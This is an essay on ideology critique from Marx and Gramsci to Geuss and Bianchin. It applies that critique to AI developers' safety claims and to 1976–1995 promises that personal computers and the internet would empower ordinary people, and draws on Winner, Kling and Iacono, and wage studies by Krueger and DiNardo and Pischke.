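# Ideology critique of AI safety claims, and its precedent in computing's promises of empowerment

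## What ideology means in Marx, Gramsci and later critical theory

A company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) tells the public that its product is dangerous and that people can trust the company to handle the danger. These claims help the company, and the question is what, if anything, follows from that.

Ideology critique is the study of beliefs that suit whoever already holds power. Critics try to show that such a belief misleads people and helps keep an unjust or one-sided arrangement in place, and to explain how people came to hold it. The method comes from nineteenth-century Marxism. Since the 1980s, critics of technology have applied it to the promise that computers would give ordinary people more power. Some now apply it to safety claims, meaning AI developers' public statements about the dangers of AI or how well they handle them. They argue that these claims win trust, shape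 regulation in the companies' favour and provide a reason for building the technology. A developer can answer that the dangers are real and that keeping quiet about them would be worse.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025), writers use the word "ideology" for worldviews, party doctrines, culture, mystification and much else, so it is doubtful whether any single concept lies behind it. In the critical sense, an ideology consists of widespread beliefs or practices that mislead people and, by doing so, help keep an unjust or one-sided arrangement in place. In the descriptive sense, an ideology is a group's outlook, with no judgement on whether it is true or harmful. AI developers have an ideology in the descriptive sense, and so do trade unions, churches and the critics of AI developers. Confusion arises when a writer shows only that people in an industry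 share an outlook, and readers conclude that they have an ideology in the critical sense.

### Ruling ideas and false consciousness

The French philosopher Antoine Destutt de Tracy coined the word "ideology" in 1796 to name a science of ideas. He thought desire leads people into error by making them see what they want to see, and that schools could teach them to correct for it. Napoleon, who was courting Catholic opinion, attacked him and his colleagues for dealing in abstractions, and the word has had negative connotations ever since.

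Karl Marx read Destutt de Tracy in Paris in 1844 and copied out several pages. On Roberts's reading, in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, Marx and his collaborator Friedrich Engels went on using "ideology" much as Destutt de Tracy had, for the project of reforming society by correcting people's ideas, but thought the project ridiculous. In their view, lawyers, politicians and moralists were prone to it because they work with words and so overrate what words can do. Roberts regards as almost entirely fiction the usual story that Marx changed "ideology" from a name for a cure for illusion into a name for illusion itself.

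If Roberts is right, the idea later critics wanted from Marx appears elsewhere in the same manuscripts, in a short passage on ruling ideas. In *The German Ideology*, which he drafted with Engels in 1845 and 1846, Marx argued that the class in control of material production also controls "the means of mental production", and that people who lack those means are generally subject to its ideas. Members of a ruling class think, as everyone does, and because they decide so much of what their society produces, they also decide which ideas it produces and circulates, without needing to conspire. His example was a country where crown, aristocracy and bourgeoisie compete for power and have to share it. The separation of powers becomes the dominant doctrine there, and people mistake a description of their own country's political arrangement for an eternal law.

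Marx added that any class trying to replace the one above it must present its own interest as the common interest of society and its ideas as the only rational ones. He thought this works because it is partly true, and in a marginal note on the illusion of common interests he wrote that "in the beginning this illusion is true". At first the rising class shares a good deal with the other groups that are out of power, because its own separate interest has not yet had room to develop. When the French bourgeoisie overthrew the aristocracy, many workers could rise who could not have risen before, though only by becoming bourgeois themselves.

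That note makes it harder to use Marx to dismiss a company's claims quickly. A firm that presents its own success as good for everyone may, for the time being, be right, so the claim gives a critic a reason to look further but does not by itself show an error. Marx expected the overlap of interests to shrink, and opposition to the new class to grow sharper, once that class was settled in power. Whether a claim to speak for the common interest misleads therefore depends partly on when it is made.

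Marx also noticed a split inside the ruling class between the people who do its thinking and the people who run its affairs. The thinkers make their living by perfecting the class's picture of itself, while the others are too busy to have many illusions. The two groups can become quite hostile to each other, but Marx held that the hostility disappears by itself as soon as something endangers the whole class. He gave no case in support, and the prediction could easily fail, but it suggests examining what moralists employed by an organisation do when its survival is at stake.

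None of this is proof, because the passage is short, its examples are brief, and Marx did not explain how control over the production of ideas leads the people who receive them to believe them. Elsewhere in the same chapter he wrote that the notions of the German philosophers did not exist for the mass of workers and so needed no refuting, which is hard to reconcile with the later picture of workers who have accepted the ideas of the ruling class. An AI company is also not a class in Marx's sense, and a critic would have to establish how much of the public's information about AI it controls.

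The phrase "false consciousness" comes from Engels, who used it in a letter to the historian Franz Mehring in July 1893, ten years after Marx's death. Engels wrote that the ideologist thinks consciously but with a false consciousness, because he believes his ideas grew out of earlier ideas when the material conditions of life were driving them. The ideologist is sincere but mistaken about where his ideas come from, and Engels's description does not strictly require his conclusions to be wrong. It does imply that he could not admit the real source of his beliefs to himself and go on holding them in the same way.

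Later Marxists used "false consciousness" much more broadly. In the party disputes around Lenin, "class consciousness" came to mean the correct line and "false consciousness" any departure from it. The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács, writing in 1923, and later the German theorists of the Frankfurt School treated consciousness as false when someone mistakes a fragment of society for the whole. That use led easily to the meaning most readers now know, in which false consciousness is the condition of oppressed people who misjudge their own interests.

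Marx and Engels left no finished theory of ideology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ideology, scholars have had to build one by connecting scattered remarks to other themes in their writings, and the results conflict. Some start from the claim that social position shapes thought, which makes ideology a neutral term, since socialists have a social position too. Others start from the remarks about ruling ideas and define ideology as something that supports domination. Still others draw on the account in Marx's *Capital* of how markets make social relations look like mysterious powers of things, although Marx never called that ideology. Calling AI safety claims "ideology in Marx's sense" therefore tells readers little unless the critic specifies which reading is meant.

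### Gramsci on hegemony and common sense

Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937) led the Italian Communist Party until Mussolini's government imprisoned him in 1926. Between 1929 and 1935 he filled about three thousand pages of notebooks, subject to prison censorship and with no plan to publish them. He was trying to understand a practical defeat. Marxists had expected economic crisis to bring down the capitalist states of western Europe, but when the crisis came in Italy, a large part of the population turned to fascism.

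Gramsci's answer was hegemony, by which he meant leadership that a group wins by consent, by making its aims seem to be everyone's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci*, he combined two older uses of the word: Russian Marxists had used it for the workers' hegemony over their allies in a coalition, and Italian writers of the previous century had used it for building popular consent to a newly unified state. Gramsci still saw a role for force, and once described the modern state as "hegemony protected by the armour of coercion". But the state relies on police and army mainly when consent fails, and in ordinary times schools, churches, newspapers and private associations maintain that consent.

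A class that wants to lead by this kind of consent must give up some of its immediate interests to keep other groups on its side, and Gramsci thought one could gauge how far it had done so. He called the resulting alliance, held together by shared politics and culture, a "historical bloc". His main example of a failure to build one was Italian unification. The northern bourgeoisie never brought the southern poor into its alliance, and the state it built stayed weak because it lacked popular support. Allies in a bloc gain something real, so Gramsci's account differs from one in which rulers simply deceive the public. An analyst following Gramsci would want to know what the allies gained.

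Intellectuals hold such an alliance together. Gramsci defined the term broadly to include managers, technicians, civil servants, scientists and anyone else whose social role is to organise non-specialists and explain things to them. "Organic" intellectuals grow up with a particular class and turn its practical activity into general principles. "Traditional" intellectuals, such as clergy and philosophers, survive from an earlier order and keep a prestige that makes them look independent. The philosopher Benedetto Croce was his main example of a traditional intellectual. Gramsci argued that Croce's endorsement of liberalism had helped keep radical southern intellectuals from allying with the peasants. He attributed this influence to Croce's prestige, and his argument doesn't require that landowners paid Croce.

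Intellectuals work on common sense, by which Gramsci meant the mixed and partly contradictory ideas that people take for granted. Gramsci (1932), in *The Study of Philosophy and of Historical Materialism*, began from the proposition that everyone is a philosopher, if only because everyone speaks a language and every language contains a view of the world. The weakness of this everyday philosophy is that it mixes remnants of primitive thought with advanced science. But it also has a sound core, which he called good sense, as in the popular advice to think before acting on impulse.

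This gave Gramsci a different way to describe what others called false consciousness. A worker, he wrote, could almost be said to have two views of the world. One is implicit in the work through which he and his fellow workers change things. The other is the view he puts into words, which he has taken from the past without examining it. Gramsci thought hypocrisy might explain such a gap in one person or a small group, but not in large masses of people. They borrow their stated view from another group and believe it, because in normal times they live as subordinates and it fits that life. Someone whose stated beliefs contradict his practice may end up unable to decide anything.

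Gramsci also explained why beliefs survive argument. An ordinary person who loses a debate to a cleverer opponent does not change his mind, and Gramsci thought this was sensible, since otherwise he would have to change it every day. He trusts that others in his own group could answer better than he can, and he remembers once hearing the full reasons for his belief and finding them convincing, even if he can no longer repeat them. In Gramsci's view, churches keep their following by constantly repeating the same arguments and by maintaining a body of learned people who lend the faith some dignity. Hardly any member of the public can check a technical statement about an AI system, and Gramsci's account suggests that they would instead rely on people they trust in their own group, without assuming that they are stupid.

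For Gramsci, ideology is mainly something that rival groups fight over. He gave the word what he called a higher meaning, a worldview that shows itself in art, law and economic life and holds a social bloc together. Every group that aims to lead needs one. A socialist party has to win its own hegemony, with its own intellectuals and allies, and people come to understand their position by living through the struggle between opposing hegemonies. Calling a view ideological in this sense describes what it does for a group and leaves open whether it is sound, so his concept is largely descriptive. It is not wholly so, because he clearly wanted to end borrowed worldviews that keep their holders passive. But he needed reasons beyond their being ideological to condemn them.

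The descriptive concept of ideology treats both sides of a dispute over AI alike. Developers and their opponents both recruit allies, cultivate experts and try to make their aims look like everyone's. Gramsci took the hopeful view that arbitrary doctrines get weeded out and those that answer the needs of a period eventually prevail, but he offered no way to tell beforehand which doctrines are arbitrary.

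### Three lines of criticism

Twentieth-century theory divided roughly into two traditions, which Roberts traces to Lukács and Gramsci. In the first, which runs from Lukács to the Frankfurt School, ideology is a consciousness that is false because it is partial. In the second, which runs from Gramsci through the French philosopher Louis Althusser, ideology consists of the institutions and habits that shape how people act. Roberts thinks the first tradition is dead and the second worth keeping. He is most contemptuous of the textbook version, which holds that the oppressed fail to free themselves because a distorted picture of society, useful to their rulers, hides their true interests from them. He calls this account "worthless" and can cite many earlier refutations. Other sceptics argue that people put up with injustice because each of them has much to lose by resisting, whatever they believe.

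The attack seriously weakens ideology as a general theory of why the oppressed do not rebel, but it weakens a narrower use of the concept less. A critic can argue that a particular claim misleads particular people, and that this helps a particular company keep a position it ought not to have, without taking a view on why revolutions fail. The critic still has to show each of these things, and the most useful tools for doing so come from the philosophers Raymond Geuss, who sorted out the Frankfurt School's arguments in a 1981 book, and Tommie Shelby, who applied the concept to racism in 2003.

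*Theories of Ideology* (Buchanan and Levinson, 2025) summarises Geuss's version of the distinction between three kinds of criticism. An epistemic criticism faults the way people form, spread and accept a belief. A functional criticism faults the belief's effects, above all its support for an unjust order, and many functional critics add that the belief exists because it gives that support. A genetic criticism holds that anyone who learned how the belief arose and spread would have reason to drop it.

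Meritocracy, the belief that people's positions in society reflect what they deserve, shows how the lines fit together. Bianchin uses this example in *Explaining Ideology*, drawing on the philosopher Jason Stanley. The belief hides the structural causes of advantage, such as inherited wealth and the tendency of the well-off to marry one another. It makes those at the top feel entitled to their place and leads those lower down to overlook the unfairness. Stanley traces its origin to the need of the privileged to justify themselves, and holds that schools and the media pass it on.

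Bianchin argues that a belief counts as ideological only if it meets all three conditions. No single condition is enough. People often hold false beliefs by accident, a true belief can prop up a bad arrangement, and a belief with a disreputable origin can turn out to have excellent evidence behind it, so its usefulness to somebody does not make it false. Requiring all three makes the charge of ideology hard to establish, and much polemic about ideology shows only that a belief meets one condition and assumes the rest.

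The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ideology lists several kinds of epistemic fault. Faults of scope include mistaking one group's interest for everyone's, and faults of modality include mistaking something people chose for something that had to happen. Both mistakes can also be made in reverse. A campaign against crime that vilifies a few individuals, for example, may present crime as their free choice when unemployment was bound to drive someone to it. The entry also describes faults of reflective endorsement, where a person believes something only because of social facts that are no reason to believe it, and would stop believing it if they knew this. This last kind is a careful form of the genetic criticism, since it does not condemn every belief that has a social cause, which would condemn all beliefs.

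Some philosophers think this focus on belief is incomplete. Sally Haslanger objects that people also absorb from their society a language, a set of concepts and a readiness to notice certain things and overlook others, none of which is a belief that could be true or false. Buchanan and Levinson reply that such habits may depend on beliefs, so changing someone's beliefs can change the habits too. This unresolved dispute is a reason to speak of beliefs or practices, since a routine can mislead people without anyone asserting anything false.

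Ideology in the critical sense supports an arrangement that is unjust or one-sided. Someone who finds the arrangement fair will see the same belief as ordinary information, or at worst as an honest mistake. Sociology cannot establish that the arrangement is unjust or one-sided, so the critic has to argue for that judgement separately.

### Why a useful belief needs a mechanism

A functional explanation accounts for the existence or survival of a belief by its effects. On most accounts, the belief legitimates an institution's power by making it seem rightful to those who live under it. Stated without qualification, such an explanation seems to reverse cause and effect. Buchanan and Levinson compare it to saying that it rained in the forest because the trees needed water. The trees did need water and benefited from the rain, but neither fact caused it to rain.

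Bianchin sets out what would repair the explanation. A belief has the function of producing some effect if two things hold:

- the belief causes the effect;
- the belief persists because it causes the effect.

Evidence that a belief benefits someone bears, at most, on the first condition. The second requires a mechanism by which the benefit sustains the belief. In biology, natural selection is such a mechanism. Societies have several, and they leave different kinds of evidence.

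The simplest way a belief comes to serve the powerful is by intention, when someone foresees that it will be useful and spreads it for that reason. Selection is less deliberate. People spread many ideas for many motives, and the ones that serve the powerful get repeated while the rest fade. The philosopher G. A. Cohen read Marx as saying that systems of thought do not originate in class interest, but survive and adapt according to how well they promote it. Funding is a kind of selection that can work even when everyone involved is sincere. If those who gain from a view pay for the posts, journals and conferences of people who already hold it, the view will spread. This is close to what Marx meant by the means of mental production.

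An explanation of the belief in meritocracy has to show more than that the belief comforts the successful. If successful people also run schools and newspapers, find the belief agreeable and pass it on, and if the pupils and readers who absorb it leave the successful in their positions, then the belief's effect helps to reproduce it. The explanation is then complete, but whether it is true depends on whether schools and newspapers actually work like that.

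The social theorist Jon Elster thinks such functional explanations are mostly bad science, because an ingenious writer can always think up a function for any belief, and another if the first fails, so no evidence ever counts against him. Buchanan and Levinson concede the danger but reply that bad functional explanations don't discredit good ones, just as bad causal explanations don't discredit causal explanation. That seems right, but Elster's complaint still applies to anyone who only observes that a belief is convenient. Naming a mechanism opens the claim to refutation, because the mechanism may turn out to be absent.

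### Four questions to put to a safety claim

These accounts of ideology lead to four questions about any safety claim: what it leaves out or distorts, who gains from it and compared with what alternative, what keeps it in circulation, and whether its audience believes it.

An epistemic critic of a single claim looks for what it leaves out or distorts by comparing what the company said with what was known, or what the company itself knew, at the time. The evidence can come from technical reports, outside tests, internal documents and the testimony of former staff. Scope and modality are good places to begin, since a statement can be accurate word for word and still present one firm's interest as the public's, or a choice as a necessity. Where outside facts are scarce, a critic can use immanent critique, which means judging an institution by the standards it professes. Claims that legitimate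 power usually contain promises that can serve as those standards. The organiser Saul Alinsky advised radicals to make their enemies live up to their own rules, and critics can do the same with a company that has published its rules.

The functional line begins with asking who gains, and critics do this part most readily. The evidence is money, market position, favourable rules, recruits and goodwill. Critics must also ask "compared with what", because a gain is a difference between two situations. A company that warns about its own product may do better than if it had kept silent, or better than a rival that did keep silent, or it may lose customers and be worse off than either. A critic has to name the comparison and find a stand-in for it, such as a competitor that took the other course or the same company before it changed its message. Given Marx's remark on the truth in the illusion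 and Gramsci's on concessions, other people's gains count as well. If the public also benefits, the arrangement may still be one-sided, but showing this takes more evidence.

The evidence for what keeps a claim in circulation depends on the mechanism. Memos, strategy papers and participants' recollections can show intention. If a company made several claims but kept repeating only those that benefited it, or dropped a claim when it stopped being beneficial, that points to selection by benefit. To test the role of funding, one would trace grants and salaries and check whether the recipients already held their views before the money arrived. If they did, that would count against the idea that they sold their opinions, but not against the idea that money amplified them. In every case, the rival explanation is that people repeat a claim because the evidence supports it. The best check is to look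 for the same claim among people who gain nothing by it or lose by it. This check applies equally to the critics, who have interests of their own.

Critics most often skip the question of whether anyone believes a claim, perhaps because the answer seems obvious to them. A claim can mislead only people who believe it, and a company's repeating it is not evidence that anyone else does. Surveys help, but people sometimes say what they think is expected of them, so their conduct is usually better evidence: what officials write into rules, what investors pay for, and which jobs people take or leave. Belief can also differ between audiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ideology finds weak evidence that subordinate groups accept flattering accounts of their rulers. It finds better evidence that rulers themselves believe such accounts, since the people around them have good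 reason to tell them what they want to hear. A safety claim that doesn't convince the public may still persuade the company's own engineers that their work is justified, and a survey of the public would not detect this.

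## The personal computer as an equalizer, 1976 to 1988

Apple sold its first computer in 1976. Until about that time most people had never seen a computer, and the machines belonged mainly to governments, universities and large firms. The sociologist Craig Calhoun writes in *The Microcomputer Revolution?* that the American trade in small computers was worth more than a billion dollars a year by 1980. By the middle of the decade millions of households had bought a small computer. Many who wrote about these machines, and some who sold them, made a political promise about them. It was an early case of empowerment rhetoric, the claim that spreading computers or networks will by itself give ordinary people more power.

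### The promise

In *Mythinformation in the high-tech era* (1984), the political theorist Langdon Winner collected many of the advocates' statements to criticise them. J. C. R. Licklider, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1980 that "computer power to the people" was essential to a future in which most citizens know about government and take part in it. He imagined a network of home computers and television sets that would turn an election campaign into a months-long exchange between candidates, commentators and voters. Starr Roxanne Hiltz and Murray Turoff, in their 1978 book *The Network Nation*, expected computer networks to make lives "richer and freer". They thought networks would help disadvantaged groups gain the skills and social ties needed to become full members of society.

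In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the artificial intelligence researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck predicted that the wealth of nations would come to depend on information, knowledge and intelligence, as it had once depended on land, labour and capital. In their closing passage, they embraced the word "utopian" and looked forward to a general plenty that would free people from dependence and subordination. Rob Kling, who studied how organisations use computers, quotes the passage in *Reading "All About" Computerization* (1994).

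Advertisers used the same theme. In its television advertisement for the Macintosh, Apple told viewers they would see why 1984 wouldn't be like *1984*, George Orwell's novel of total surveillance. IBM, the dominant maker of large computers, had introduced its own personal computer in 1981 with a campaign built around Charlie Chaplin's Little Tramp, whom Sumner (2012) describes as a resourceful everyman. In *The Evolution of Intimacy*, Elish (2010) examined more than 500 magazine advertisements from 1984 to 1987 and placed them within a longer shift in what people associated with the computer, from military and corporate domination to "individual freedom and power".

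### Winner's four assumptions

Winner's essay appeared in June 1984 in *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for electrical engineers, so many of its readers built the systems he was writing about. He coined "mythinformation" for the "almost religious conviction" that widespread use of computers and easy access to electronic information will automatically produce a better world.

Some of the people Winner quoted were more careful than the word "automatically" in his definition suggests. Licklider wrote that the information revolution was bringing a key that "may open the door" to greater participation, and a technology can be essential to that without being enough to bring it about. The British author Tom Stonier, whom Kling quotes, fits the definition much better, because he predicted that the post-industrial economy would do away with authoritarianism and war. Winner's answer to the careful advocates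 was that they seldom proposed any deliberate action to bring about the society they hoped for, such as new institutions or limits on concentrated power, and so wrote as if the spread of computers would be enough.

He reduced their political argument to four assumptions:

- people lack information;
- information is knowledge;
- knowledge is power;
- wider access to information strengthens democracy and makes social power more equal.

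A critic can test each step of this kind of argument separately, as with the later argument that careful companies must build AI first.

Winner thought the supposed shortage of information was mostly a shortage of education. Building well-stocked libraries where there were none would be the obvious remedy if a lack of information caused illiteracy and poor schooling, but the libraries would do little good unless people had learned to use them. He also observed that computer enthusiasts were not known for demanding more public money for libraries and schools, which already supplied information cheaply.

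The step from information to knowledge fails for a related reason. Winner pointed out that the US Army was turning away a fairly high percentage of recruits because they could not read its manuals. They had taken in plenty of information from school, television and ordinary life, but had not learned to turn it into practical skills. He added that what the enthusiasts called information was largely data that big organisations need to run their affairs, such as share prices, airline traffic and military intelligence, and that most of it quickly loses its value. *Business Week* had recommended home computers because, it said, a household is like a small business, with supplies to track and salaries to pay. Winner questioned the need for them, since people had run homes before microelectronics.

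He accepted that knowledge sometimes brings power. A citrus farmer who knows that frost is coming can protect the crop, and a candidate who knows public opinion has an advantage in an election. But he did not think knowledge automatically brings power, especially power over other people. He thought a person could have knowledge and remain in a state of "enlightened impotence". A worker may understand exactly why a company is closing a plant and still be unable to stop it.

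Winner argued that democracy rests on the belief that people are capable of governing themselves and have a right to do so. Plenty of information does not establish that right. If citizens avoid politics because they have few chances to hold office or influence policy, a society can create more chances, and if the choices bore them, it can offer better ones. As a warning, he cited the decline in voting in the United States as television replaced neighbourhood and precinct politics. He thought that following the news on a screen let people feel involved without doing anything. This is his weakest objection, because the two trends may have had separate causes, and because viewers could not answer a television set, whereas Hiltz and Turoff were writing about networks on which people could talk to one another and organise.

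Winner's best argument, which does not depend on any of the four assumptions, is that power is relative. He was replying to the journalist John Markoff, who had written that the small machine on the desktop would soon have enough computing power to be "an effective equalizer". Revolutionaries had once believed that arming the people would be enough to overthrow established authority, but the defeat of the Paris Commune in 1871 showed that the larger and better-equipped force usually wins. Winner wrote that using a personal computer no more makes someone a match for the National Security Agency than flying a hang glider makes them a match for the US Air Force. If a citizen and an agency both get ten times as much computing power, the agency's proportional lead stays the same.

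An advocate could reply that Winner chose the wrong comparison. By 1984 large organisations had used computers for decades and were not going to give them up. Without cheap personal computers, only those organisations would have had computers, and compared with that, personal computers might narrow the gap between organisations and citizens a little. Winner partly conceded this when he allowed that low-cost computing might shift the baseline of influence. His argument refutes the claim that the personal computer would make citizens the equals of governments and corporations, but it does not show that citizens would have been better off without it.

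He also reprinted older promises of the same kind. In 1842 J. A. Etzler promised a paradise within ten years, in which machines would provide everything people desired without labour. In 1924 Joseph Hart welcomed electricity as "a decentralizing form of power" that would restore a feeling of control and freedom. Such failures give readers reason to ask what is different about a new prediction, though they cannot prove it wrong. Enthusiasts made the same promise for the internet in the 1990s.

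### The direction of the power shift

Winner granted that the story contained "elements of truth". Industrial countries were becoming service economies, and some of the new services relied on sophisticated computer systems. He also agreed with the enthusiasts that computers change who holds power, but he thought they were wrong about the direction of the change.

Winner expected large transnational corporations to gain most, because they were best placed to use improvements in efficiency and control. With good communications, a company could close an office in Sunnyvale and open one in Singapore, and towns and even countries would have to bargain for its favour. He named public bureaucracies, intelligence agencies and the armed forces as the other main beneficiaries. People who banked, shopped and sent mail electronically would leave records that others could match and search. He thought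 this might make them cautious about political activity even if nobody misused the records. He also cited studies, including some by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, suggesting that most new jobs would be poorly paid service work for janitors, hospital orderlies and fast-food staff.

His evidence was weaker than his argument. For the claim that powerful groups adapt computers to keep control, he relied chiefly on *Computers and Politics*, a 1982 book by James Danziger and colleagues on American local governments, which are quite different from intelligence agencies or multinational companies. He concluded, as a "best guess", that any computer revolution would have a "distinctly conservative character". The anthropologist Bryan Pfaffenberger took a similar position in a 1988 essay on the social meaning of the personal computer, subtitled "Why the Personal Computer Revolution Was No Revolution".

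Winner called mythinformation an ideology in the descriptive sense, meaning "a set of beliefs that expresses the needs and aspirations of a group", in this case the people who build, run, improve and sell computer systems. But the rest of his essay makes most of the case for calling it an ideology in the critical sense too. He argued that the beliefs distort the role of computers in society, and he suggested that this helps those who already have power, because people who expect computers to bring equality see no need to design institutions that would produce it or to restrain the organisations that are gaining. He did not explain why the hopes of engineers and salesmen spread to everyone else.

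### How the promise stayed in circulation

Rob Kling and Suzanne Iacono supplied that account in 1988 and in later papers. They argued that computers spread partly through what they called computerization movements, in which advocates promote computer systems as a way to bring about a new social order. Their five main examples were urban information systems, office automation, computer-based education, personal computing and artificial intelligence. Hara and Rosenbaum (2007), in *Revising the Conceptualization of Computerization Movements*, explain that Kling and Iacono modelled the idea on sociologists' accounts of social movements. A computerization movement has organisations that raise money, hold meetings and lend it the prestige of recognised leaders. It may also face organised opponents. Its members share five beliefs:

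- computers are central to a better society;
- better computers will improve society further;
- more computing is better than less, and there is no limit to where it is appropriate;
- nobody loses from computerization;
- uncooperative people are the main obstacle.

The last two beliefs do the most to protect the movement from criticism. People who think nobody loses have no reason to look for losers, and blaming uncooperative people lets them explain away any system that fails.

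Kling and Iacono argued that such beliefs help "legitimate relatively high levels of computing investment" inside organisations, a passage Davenport and Horton quote in *Computerization Movements as a Frame for E-Government Studies*. A manager who cannot prove that a new system will pay for itself can still defend it as part of a better future. *Computing and Social Change*, by Gimlin and Rule, quotes Kling and Iacono's further argument that the movements helped create the conditions for the computer industry to grow, and that as it grew, sellers such as IBM themselves became powerful advocates of automation.

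This further step supplies the kind of mechanism a functional explanation needs. In Kling and Iacono's account, the belief encourages spending that enriches computer firms, and the firms use some of the money to spread the belief.

The obvious rival explanation is that organisations bought computers because computers were useful. Gimlin and Rule describe the research on this as ambiguous, and Kling doubted that the pursuit of efficiency was the main force behind the spending. A movement may therefore have made a difference, but the research does not show how much. Even if a machine did not pay for itself, a buyer in 1984 might reasonably have expected it to.

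Kling's later work suggests another explanation for why the promise lasted. He argued that hopeful books about computers follow genre conventions that lead authors to describe how a technology would work if everyone cooperated. One reviewer of office software praised programs that schedule meetings automatically and conceded that they are useless unless everyone keeps an electronic diary up to date, but he never explained what would get people to do so. Kling expected such optimistic books to outsell careful studies because they capture readers' imaginations. If that is why the promise lasted, it survived more because it appealed to readers than because it served the powerful, which would weaken the functional explanation.

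Davenport and Horton saw a more direct filter while taking part in European e-government projects in the early 2000s. To win funding, applicants had to describe their plans in the prevailing rhetoric and fit them to a standard template. The projects rarely produced anything ready for a market, but they strengthened ties between companies, officials and academics, who went on to write more proposals together. This account is participants' testimony about a handful of projects, two decades after the first personal computers, but it does describe people being paid to repeat a belief. A critic of the earlier period would need to document the same thing.

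Hara and Rosenbaum object that Kling and Iacono took most of their examples from inside organisations, although some movements, such as open-source software, developed mainly outside them. They also argue that the concept groups very different movements together and overemphasises utopian hopes. When they sorted 41 movements into groups, they found that no single test of success would suit them all. If the mechanism fits every technology, whether or not it catches on, it cannot explain why the personal computer caught on.

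It is also hard to tell how many people believed the promise. *Reconstructing Domesticity for the Information Age* attributes the spread of home computers largely to the idea of a computer revolution. But by Elish's figures, only about 6.5 per cent of American households used a computer at home in 1984, and just over 14 per cent in 1986. Nearly three-quarters of the advertisements in her sample came from *TIME*, which she takes as a sign that sellers were still mainly targeting business customers. People who bought a computer for accounts or games may not have expected it to redistribute power. The promise may have mattered most to managers deciding what their organisations should buy.

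### Who gained at work

If computers were equalizers, some gap between people with less and people with more should have narrowed as computers spread. Wages offer the best-measured test, although they capture only part of what Licklider and Winner meant by power. In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1991), the economist Alan Krueger used a large US government survey in which the share of workers who said they used a computer directly in their jobs rose from 24.6 per cent in October 1984 to 37.4 per cent in October 1989.

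In 1989 computer users earned 38.4 per cent more per hour than other workers. Much of that gap reflected differences in schooling, experience and the like, so Krueger estimated an equation of the form

ln W = Xβ + αC + ε

Here W is a worker's hourly wage, X stands for measured characteristics such as education and union membership, and C is 1 for workers who use a computer at work and 0 for those who do not. ε covers whatever the survey did not measure. The coefficient α gives the pay difference between users and non-users who are alike in the measured characteristics. The difference fell to 20.6 per cent with the basic characteristics included, and to 11.4 per cent with detailed controls for occupation and industry. Krueger estimated the premium at roughly 10 to 15 per cent.

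The benefits were unevenly spread. Between 1984 and 1989 the gap in computer use between college graduates and high-school graduates grew from 22 to 29 percentage points, and the gap between white and Black workers grew from about 6 to about 11. Krueger also found that each extra year of schooling raised pay by about 7.6 per cent in 1984 and 8.6 per cent in 1989. When he held computer use constant, that one-point increase shrank to about 0.6 points. Across his models, the spread of computers accounted for a third to a half of the growing reward for education, so on these estimates computers helped people who were already ahead.

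Women's use of computers gives the advocates some support. In 1989 about 43 per cent of working women used a computer in their jobs, compared with 32 per cent of men. If the wage premium for computer use is real, this helped women's pay relative to men's. But many of these women were secretaries, whose premium was around 9 per cent and who mostly used computers for word processing. They earned more by operating an employer's equipment, which is not the independence that *The Network Nation* or Apple had offered.

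Krueger found that people who used a computer only at work earned about 17.7 per cent more than people who used none, while those who used one only at home earned about 7 per cent more. In a separate survey of young high-school graduates, using a computer for recreation had no significant effect on pay. Pay was thus more strongly associated with computer use at work than with use of the home machines in which the advocates had put their hopes. Krueger also found that the premium for computer use was 20.4 per cent among non-union workers and 7.8 per cent among union members, a gap he attributed to unions' tendency to compress pay differences. That fits Winner's view that institutions decide how the gains from a technology are shared.

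All these results rest on the assumption that the computer itself raised pay. DiNardo and Pischke (1997) challenged that assumption in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, using three large German surveys. They found a wage premium for German computer users very similar to the American one, but they also found large premiums for workers who used calculators, telephones, pens or pencils, and for those who worked sitting down. Almost everyone can use a pencil, so employers have no reason to pay extra for the skill. More likely, well-paid jobs tend to be desk jobs, and employers gave computers to people who already earned more.

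The pencil result leaves open whether computers affected wages, but it shows that a comparison of this kind cannot separate the effect of a tool from the advantages of the people who use it. Spitz-Oener (2007) writes in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* that the result effectively halted research on the question until she took it up again with a later round of the German data. In *Computers and the Wage Structure*, the sociologist Michael Handel added that Krueger's premium, worth about as much as two years of schooling, seemed far too large for learning to use an office computer. He also found that most of the growth in inequality since 1979 came in the early 1980s, too early for computers to have been the main cause, and that their use at work had some equalizing effects. David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Krueger defended a larger role for computers. They estimated that computers might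 explain 30 to 50 per cent of the extra growth in demand for skilled workers since 1970, as summarised in NBER's *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*.

The dispute matters less for the equalizer promise than for labour economics. If Krueger is right, computers widened the pay gap between workers with more and less education, and if DiNardo and Pischke are right, computers went to people who were already well paid and may have changed little. Neither finding shows the general levelling that the advocates predicted, though women's pay and the equalizing effects Handel reported are partial exceptions. None of this tests Winner's larger claim that corporations and security agencies would gain power over citizens, because wage surveys don't measure surveillance or political influence.

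### Why the critique worked here

The advocates predicted that as computers became cheap and common, differences between rich and poor would shrink and ordinary people would gain influence. Computers did become cheap and common within a few years, so a critic could compare the prediction with what happened. Krueger could not have measured whether a vaguer promise, such as that computers would enrich human life, had come true.

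The sellers' interest was also clear, since IBM and Apple put their names on the advertisements and earned money from each machine. The academics are a harder case, because a professor who hoped for electronic democracy may not have profited from any sales. Kling and Iacono's account covers such people without accusing them of anything, since a sincere advocate can help justify a purchase as well as a salesman can.

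Finally, the critics could point to people whom the promise had failed. American college graduates earned 38 per cent more than high-school graduates in 1979 and 55 per cent more by 1989. Whatever share of that change computers caused, an equalizer should first have helped the workers who fell behind, and few of them used computers at work. In 1989, 58 per cent of college graduates did, compared with under 8 per cent of workers who had not finished high school.

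## The internet and "The Californian Ideology", 1995

By the early 1990s the promise of empowerment had spread from personal computers to the internet. Businesses and households were starting to join the network, which US taxpayers had largely paid for during its first twenty years. In San Francisco, Louis Rossetto and a small team launched *Wired*, a magazine that reported on the change and celebrated it. Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, media theorists at the University of Westminster in London, named the magazine's outlook in their essay *The Californian Ideology*. The art and politics magazine *Mute* published it in September 1995, and a longer version appeared in the journal *Science as Culture* in 1996.

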